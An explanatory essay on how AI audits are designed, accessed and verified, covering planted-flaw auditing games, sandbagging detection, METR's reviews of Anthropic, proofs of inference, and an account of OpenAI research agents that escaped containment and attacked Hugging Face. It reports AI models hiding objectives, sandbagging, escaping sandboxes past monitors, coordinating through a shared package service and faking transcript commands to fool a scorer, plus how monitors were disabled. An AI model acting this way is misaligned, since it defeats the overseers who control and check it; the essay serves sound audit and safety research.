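An auditor cannot learn from realistic tests how many problems she would miss. The value of a pass depends on how likely the audit is to catch problems, which researchers can estimate by planting known flaws in models and asking auditors to find them. Canaries serve the same purpose in privacy audits.

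Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

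Turning such a score into a power estimate takes the same statistics as a privacy audit. If auditors find k of n planted flaws, the Clopper-Pearson limit gives the lowest power that is reasonably compatible with the result:

| Planted flaws found | Power is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 40 of 50 | 68% |
| 14 of 14 | 81% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Three successes out of three are thus compatible with a power of only 37%. The single failure is even weaker evidence, since a method with 90% power would still fail one time in ten. All four teams also examined the same flaw, so the result reflects how well different auditors can find that flaw and provides little evidence about how many kinds of flaw any of them would find.

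Auditors also need to examine sound models, because an auditor who calls every model flawed will catch every planted flaw. Marks and colleagues used a single model, so their game can't measure the false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate also takes many models. Even if auditors clear all ten sound models they examine, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

False alarms were a serious problem in a game that UK AISI published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", and another team tried ten methods of identifying them but could not do so reliably. Methods that used only the models' answers failed, and those that used internal activations were more promising but inconsistent. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so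 an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is, because the training brings out any hidden ability.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted flaws on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, which contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as a secret political loyalty. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. The benchmark compares how often an AI agent uncovers the behaviours with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, so the power of a method in isolation can be a poor guide to the power of an audit that uses it. For estimating an audit's power, the number of behaviours matters more than the number of models. If an auditor found all 14 behaviours, and they were a random sample of the flaws that concern her, she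 could claim a power of about 80%. To claim 99%, she would need to find all of about 300 behaviours sampled in the same way.

Researchers can test monitors in a similar way by telling a model to misbehave. UK AISI instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reported that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without safeguards succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor therefore caught at most 55% of this model's attempts, and possibly fewer, because some of the others may have failed undetected. It caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so a single power figure would hide large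 differences between kinds of misbehaviour.

### Planted and natural flaws

A power estimate applies to real audits only if natural flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, and there are reasons to expect errors in both directions. Marks and colleagues taught their model about the reward model's biases through invented documents that stayed in the training data, so an auditor who found them had most of the answer. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training has no such documents describing it. Auditors in a game also know there is probably something to find, so they may search longer than they would in a routine review.

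A planted flaw may be harder to find than a natural one, because the people who plant it often work hard to hide it. *AuditBench*, for example, trained its models not to confess. The auditing agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, and training against confession made the audit harder still. An auditor could therefore report high or low power for the same method by choosing how to make the test models.

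Auditors can instead test their methods on natural flaws that people have already found, though these are a biased sample. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and checked it against cases that staff had identified by hand. Cheating that staff could spot is probably also easier for a monitor to spot, so the estimate of what it misses is likely too low. UK AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. OpenAI's automated audit, run again on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, would have revealed calculator hacking before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

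Trials with deliberately flawed models overstate an audit's power if those models do not recognise the audit and the real model does. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report included such trials as part of its argument that the company's models had no consistent dangerous goals. A fairer estimate would use flawed models at least as good at recognising audits as the real model, and would have to be repeated as models improve.

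## What outside auditors are allowed to see and publish

Even a skilled auditor can examine only what the developer lets her see. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, only the teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. In a real audit, the developer decides how much access the auditor gets, and often how much of her report the public can read. A report that finds no problems is therefore evidence of safety only if the auditor had enough access to find a problem and was free to publish it.

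The chance that readers learn of a serious problem is the chance that the auditor finds it multiplied by the chance that she then reports it. Suppose again that 20% of systems violate their guarantee and that an audit finds 80% of violations. If the auditor publishes everything she finds, a system with a clean report still has a 4.8% chance of violating its guarantee. If only half of her findings reach the public, readers learn of just 40% of violations and that chance rises to 13%, but readers who know only her detection rate will still think it is 4.8%.

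### How much an auditor takes on trust

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who have a model's weights can build stronger attacks, study how the model works internally and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. It also argues that auditors should see training methods, code, data and the developer's own test results, because these help them decide where to look. Privacy research supports this second point, since auditors found most of the false guarantees by reading code or recording a program's internal steps.

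Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tells readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to assume:

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company tells her; her findings mostly concern one system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
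| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, because she sees more non-public information and examines the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive her about anything important | Not yet feasible |

According to Brundage and colleagues, even the best audits at the start of 2026 relied heavily on companies telling the truth. For an audit to reach the top level, the auditor would have to be sure that the company had no undisclosed model, log or test result that would change her conclusion. She can't be sure of that from documents if the company chooses which ones to hand over. Brundage and colleagues say that the obstacles to the two highest levels are both technical and organisational, and they want companies and governments to fund research on removing them.

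They also suggest ways to show auditors secret material safely. A few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise what is too sensitive to share. With the second method, the auditor must also trust the summary.

### METR's engagements with developers

METR publishes the main terms of its work with companies, so outsiders can follow how its access has grown. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team read Anthropic's unredacted argument and asked questions about it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in much the same way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material that Anthropic supplied for the March review and that the May review also used.

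For the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In October, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they have access comparable to an employee's and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

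| Engagement | Materials | Dates | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written answers, interviews | August 20 to October 28, 2025 | Checked METR's review before publication; changed nothing |
| Reviews of two Anthropic reports from February 2026 | Text of five passages missing from the public sabotage report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions; more non-public material for the second review | Published March 12 and May 8, 2026 | Kept the five passages out of its own public report |
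| Pilot with four companies | Internal models; information on capabilities, internal use, monitoring and pace of progress | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | No approval of the public report; could redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report | Internal version of the report | Published October 20, 2026 | Could veto or redact; did neither |
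| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | August 12 to October 29, 2026 | Could redact anything non-public; redacted most of the key evidence |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic | Internal tools, company equipment, workspace | From October 2026 | No veto; can require some redactions |

The 2025 review shows how an auditor with little other evidence can check a company's statements. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on, for example that the company had not trained the model to hide dangerous abilities and that it had told METR about any surprising new capability. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, so that those who knew better could notice a false one. It also asked to interview staff who had not yet seen the answers and compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic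 asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

In one checklist answer, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Pressure of this kind had made Google's model mention fewer of its hacks. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an auditor who accepts a company's answers depends on the company's knowledge of its own systems as well as its honesty. METR could not directly verify another answer, an estimate of how much more computation had gone into one model than into an earlier one.

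Auditors with access to working systems can find things that no document contains. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The exercise also gave some reassurance, because the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that the same tricks would be very hard for current models. METR's *Updates* records a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new vulnerabilities.

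Broader access also changed what METR was willing to conclude. Based on the pilot, METR judged that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not make one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR says it could state this limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

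### Leaving without notice

Until a company in the pilot approved the use of its non-public information in the public report, it could withdraw without METR disclosing this to the public. METR gave each company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

Letting companies withdraw from a joint audit after reading their private reports can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies take part, three have a serious problem, and two of those three withdraw. The public report then covers eight companies, one of which has a serious problem. Readers see a rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 30%, and they can't correct for the difference because they don't know that anyone left.

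There is no evidence that any company left the pilot. The four that stayed include some of the largest developers, and the report's conclusions about them were not especially favorable. Selection bias would be a more serious objection if the report had found no problems at any of them.

METR says it offered the exit because it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and some of its later decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and mentioned them in the report only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its findings, but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

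The option to withdraw may have persuaded companies to join that would otherwise have refused, and a biased sample of four can be more useful than none. But an auditor could keep much of this benefit and remove most of the bias by publishing the list of participants at the start. Companies could still leave, and readers would know. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before the results are known, so that a disappointing trial can't go unreported without anyone noticing.

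The pilot improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. This time, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

### The redacted assessment of November 2026

METR saw far more in its study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic than in its document reviews, but could publish much less of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks. They examined internal benchmark scores and data on training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

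Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so readers can't tell from the cancellation what the check would have found. But a company that can cancel part of an audit midway can avoid an unwelcome result without redacting anything. Because METR disclosed the cancellation, readers know that the question was not answered.

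METR faced tighter restrictions on what it could publish than on what it could see. It could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they were meant to hide.

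These redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Readers who can't see the material can't judge whether METR chose the best interpretation. Some of the public evidence is ambiguous too. Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The internal measures might have helped readers choose between these explanations.

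Readers of METR's May review could follow its main objections because they concerned survey results in Anthropic's own report. In November, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

A report may have few redactions because the company showed its auditors little that needed protecting. Anthropic could veto the whole misalignment review that Jurkovic and colleagues published two weeks earlier, and it removed nothing. But the reviewers had seen only the internal version of one report, so Anthropic had much less to protect. As auditors see more, they will probably have to withhold more, so reports with more redactions may rest on better evidence.

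### The reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private. Some of it could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company's solution is to show evaluators this information and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

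The safety argument for these redactions has some force, because if the danger is that AI research is accelerating, publishing the methods behind the acceleration could make it worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose explains a particular deletion. An auditor who has read the deleted text can judge this better.

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review the redactions in its sabotage report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. It found that the redactions were small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers what kind of evidence one important redaction had removed. The published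 report then said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computation, but did not disclose the estimate. In November 2026, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions but, according to Brinsa, did not endorse it.

Cotra's case for publishing the evidence also counts against relying on an auditor's private judgment. Brundage and colleagues think that publication alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Cotra's objection seems stronger than theirs for questions that have no settled method, such as the rate of research acceleration. It is weaker for problems such as a flaw in a monitoring system, which an expert can confirm and the public has little need to see in detail before the company fixes it.

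Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a shorter version to everyone else. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Auditors must keep secrets well for companies to share them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the chance of a leak, but it means fewer colleagues can spot a mistake. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

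### Who pays and who can end the access

An auditor who depends on a company may look less hard for problems, interpret ambiguous evidence more favorably, or leave out a finding. Any of these makes a clean report weaker evidence, even if the auditor never writes anything false.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators such as METR "employee-like access", and cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. The essay makes four main objections:

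- METR's staff are too close to the companies. METR itself has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.
- METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.
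- METR's money is not fully separate from Anthropic's. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is what those companies sell. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas METR's staff know that the company could ask them to leave.

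The funding objection is the least convincing of these. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR says it is funded by donations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It took no payment for the acceleration assessment and used the free model access mostly to analyse data. A donor with a stake in Anthropic could still influence METR, but an auditor that Anthropic paid directly would have a more obvious conflict of interest.

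An audit team of two and a half people working for eleven weeks does about half a year of one person's work, at a company with thousands of staff. Auditors, like accountants, don't need to match a company's headcount, but a team this small can examine only a few questions in depth and has to rely on the company's staff to explain what the records mean.

METR's policy is to reduce personal conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. In November it disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Readers can discount a finding when they know about a conflict, but they still can't know what a more independent auditor would have found. Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules, including waiting periods before people move between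 auditing and industry in either direction.

Gyges ranks the company's power to end the arrangement last among the objections, but that power probably has the most effect on what an auditor publishes. Friendships at the company affect some auditors, and readers can take them into account once they know about them. But any auditor who needs the company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it. A reader commented under METR's pilot report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," and METR notes in its November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

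METR's record is some evidence of its independence from Anthropic. It has published serious criticisms of Anthropic's arguments, most recently that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that. But in each of those reviews METR agreed that the risk was low. It may well have been right every time, but we don't yet know whether it would publish a finding that the risk was not low about a company that was giving its staff desks, computers and access to internal systems.

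Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of this standard better than the operational part, since it can't do its embedded work without the company's cooperation. The October terms, which came a month after Gyges wrote, removed the veto over METR's reports but did not make this oversight a legal requirement.

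Having several auditors would make the public less dependent on METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. But a company with several auditors can give the most work to the most lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees company accountants in the United States. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

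## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An audit finding applies to one version of a system in one configuration, and the developer may soon change the model, its instructions or the filters around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops holding.

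Privacy software has the same problem. An auditor would have been right to approve the original research code for Private-PGM, but that approval would not have applied to the library version, which was faulty.

### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating part of a system as the whole. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates several forms of this error. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, so it had switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have.

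An auditor can easily end up testing only the best-behaved version of a system. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, replacing the simpler prompts used in research with the software and instructions of its commercial coding product could cut the rate by more than 99%. Suppose the rate is 20% in research and 0.2% in the product. An auditor who ran the product 300 times would have about a 55% chance of seeing no attacks, and would then report an upper limit of 1%, a twentieth of the true rate in the company's own research.

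Configuration drift is a gradual departure from the settings the auditor examined. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from human error, or from several unrelated changes that add up over days or weeks. In this case the agents made some of the changes themselves. On June 26 they gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages, and by July 4 they had installed add-ons that let them run commands on it. If an auditor had approved the service on June 25, the approval would have been for a configuration that had changed by July 4.

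A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts seems safe. OpenAI put each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access and let the agents fetch packages from a shared service, both of which are common arrangements. But the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and about 1,200 agents used it to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. A test of one agent in one sandbox would have had almost no chance of detecting this collaboration.

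Finally, a company's product may have safeguards that its internal research systems lack. OpenAI's customers get classifiers that block dangerous hacking tasks, and they can have a second model review risky actions before they run. When OpenAI tested this second model on records of the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions. An audit of the product could have correctly reported that its safeguards worked, while tens of thousands of agents ran without them inside the company. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the research model, which pre-release testing would not have covered because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

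Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically conduct in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of a public interface. Auditors would also hold extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

### Detecting a change from the answers

To monitor a public interface, an auditor can keep a sample of answers from the model she examined, send the same prompts to the interface later and compare the two sets. Statistically, this is the same problem as membership inference, since she is trying to tell two probability distributions apart from samples. The number of answers she needs depends on how much the change affects them. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives these figures:

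| Change in how often a certain kind of answer appears | Answers needed from each system |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 60% | About 390 |
| From 50% to 51% | About 39,000 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |

A provider that swaps a large model for a much cheaper one will change many answers, so a small test should catch it. A change that doubles the rate of a rare dangerous failure matters far more to a safety auditor and is much harder to detect. A provider can also hide a substitution by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If it sends a tenth of them, a ten-point difference between the models shrinks to one point, and the auditor needs a hundred times as many answers to detect it.

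Harmless changes, such as new hardware or a different way of rounding numbers, can also alter a model's answers slightly, and a sensitive enough test will detect the difference. The auditor then knows that something has changed but not whether it affects safety.

Internal evidence is much more informative. In *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an answer. Someone with a copy of the model can repeat the computation and compare fingerprints. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But it needs the provider's cooperation, and few people outside the company have the weights needed to check a closed model.

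### Passing with a special configuration

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

An AI developer could similarly recognise an auditor by her account, network address or prompts, and give her a more cautious model or stricter filters than other users get. The auditor can run the equivalent of the road test by sending the same prompts through her own account and through ordinary accounts that the developer can't connect to her. If the developer identifies her by account, the two sets of answers will differ, and she can detect the difference with the sample sizes above. If it identifies her by her prompts, all the accounts will get the special treatment and she won't see a difference.

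The auditor then needs prompts that look like real use. The inequality linking failure rates in tests and in use also applies when the developer's software, rather than the model, detects tests. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, makes tests harder to detect, but a developer can also see payment details and the timing of requests, which a model usually can't. If the developer can identify the auditor almost every time, Srivastava's theorem applies, and her results cannot give a reliable estimate of the risk in use.

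Many special configurations involve no deception. SecureBio, for example, tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. In such cases the auditor knows that the tested system differs from the product, and readers need to know this too.

If the developer could prove which configuration is running, auditors would not have to infer it from the system's answers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants paid considerable attention to proofs of which model version is running. These proofs appear feasible with current methods, and an auditor could use them to check whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

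### Proving which model answered

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that binds the provider to them without revealing them. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. The proof is a zkSNARK, a kind of cryptographic proof that is small, takes far less work to check than the original computation, and reveals nothing further about the weights.

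An auditor using this method would ask for proofs while testing the model and record the commitment they refer to. If users later receive proofs that refer to the same commitment, their answers came from the model the auditor tested.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) compares the results with those of VerInf, an earlier open-source system that had produced proofs for the same model:

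| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| What one proof covers | A computation of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) | One request |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | About 19 MB |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

The tests used different hardware and tasks, so the ratios don't measure the improvement exactly. Still, a customer with a good desktop computer could check a FlashProve proof, whereas few would download 93.6 GB to check one computation.

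Producing the proofs still takes too much computation for any company to prove every answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. This is fast progress, since in February *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model.

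The provider may not need to prove every answer. If it must prove only one in a thousand, chosen at random after it has sent the answers, the average overhead falls to between 7% and 9.5%. If it secretly uses another model for 1% of its answers, each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of both coming from that model and being selected, so by the rule of three the provider will probably be caught within 300,000 answers. A company that serves millions of requests a day would reach that number quickly. But a provider that substitutes the model only once, for one important customer, would almost certainly not be caught.

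*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checking within a single computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate results, and the checker inspects a few at random. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes but gives less certainty about each answer, so it suits repeated audits. If each check has a 10% chance of exposing a false computation, 30 independent checks have a 96% chance of catching a provider that always cheats.

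Outsiders can't yet verify every figure in this field. The start-up Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that, as of August 12, the company had not disclosed which proof system it uses, and nobody outside the company could rerun its benchmarks.

Proofs of training would show that a particular dataset and procedure produced the weights. They could support claims such as "we did not train on the model's written reasoning", which METR has had to take largely on trust. However, they are not yet practical for frontier models.

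### Trusted hardware

Hardware attestation is cheaper and already available. Some processors from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can run a program in a protected area and sign a certificate that identifies the code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how an auditor can use these certificates. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program. Before sending a prompt, a user's software checks that the certificate matches the fingerprint. Public logs keep old certificates so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

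The checker has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, whereas a cryptographic proof depends only on mathematics and a correct implementation. According to noze, NVIDIA's stated protection for its H100 processor excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters much more to an auditor than to a customer worried mainly about remote hackers, because the company being audited owns the machines and can open them.

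Attestation also covers only the code inside the protected area. Miller describes a recent campaign in which a security researcher put fake secrets into prompts and watched for attempts to use them. The reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs all its models on protected hardware. A single case shows little about how secure such providers are in general, but it does show that a provider can offer attestation and still be suspected of leaking data.

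### What a proof of execution leaves open

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a program follows its stated algorithm, but Cebere and colleagues emphasise that these proofs cannot show that the privacy guarantee claimed for that algorithm is correct.

Stevens and colleagues, for example, released code for backpropagation clipping that added far too little noise. If they had committed to that code, they could still have produced a valid proof of execution for every training run. Committing to the algorithm in their paper would have exposed the bug, because they could not have produced a valid proof. Proofs of execution could therefore catch many of the faults in privacy software, including programs that shuffle their data when the theorem assumes Poisson subsampling. They work well there because a separate theorem covers the stated algorithm.

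An AI developer has no such theorem about its weights. A FlashProve proof would let an auditor's finding carry over from the model she tested to the model in use, but it wouldn't make the finding any stronger. If her audit had only a 20% chance of detecting a problem, users get no more assurance than that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have attached a valid proof to every message they sent. A proof about a model's weights also doesn't cover separate classifiers, unless the provider commits to those and proves that they ran.

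### What the Hugging Face incident refuted

The attack on Hugging Face took place during internal testing, not in a product that customers were using. But the agents broke into real systems, and the attack showed that the assumption that OpenAI's test environment kept agents away from one another and off the internet was false. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee this kind of containment.

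There had been earlier counterexamples. Agents had left one another messages during training since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI blocked the known routes on July 5 and 6 and restarted the tests on July 7. By July 8 agents had found a new way to exchange messages, and they soon regained internet access. An auditor who checked the repairs on July 6 could have found them all working.

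The failure also depended on a combination of conditions that an ordinary test would probably lack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and many of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join in. A test with solvable tasks and short time limits would have given agents much less reason to look for a way out.

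One incident can refute a claim of containment, but it is a poor measure of how often containment fails. METR found that about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part in the attack. That is a rate of a few percent or less, but the failures were not independent, so statistically they are closer to one failure than to 700. One agent set up the main message board and others found it. Of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

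The rate would not apply to OpenAI's products either, because they have extra safeguards. METR thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. However, its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation, so METR did not check the hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and noted in their draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them a much broader set. They checked how much was still missing by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.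 Few audits of AI companies have measured the completeness of their evidence in this way.

The records were not fully reliable. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command when a different one had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such substitution. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and were not confident they would have noticed if it had misled them.

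The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. In July, OpenAI called it a "pre-release model", which suggests a future product, but the August report describes it as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. METR did not investigate whether the prototype would contribute to later products indirectly, for example by generating their training data. Such a contribution would affect how relevant the incident is to models that the public will use.

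The absence of reported incidents is reassuring only if someone would have noticed any that occurred. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity on its own side until July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious investigated in depth. If the logs also recorded how many agents ran, and under which safeguards, auditors could start to compare failure rates in tests with failure rates in use.

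## The burden of proof: who must show what

In differential privacy, the developer and the auditor have separate jobs. Stevens and colleagues supplied a theorem with their training method, and Tramèr and colleagues tried to break the code. If the code had come without a theorem and the attack had failed, nobody would have called the method differentially private.

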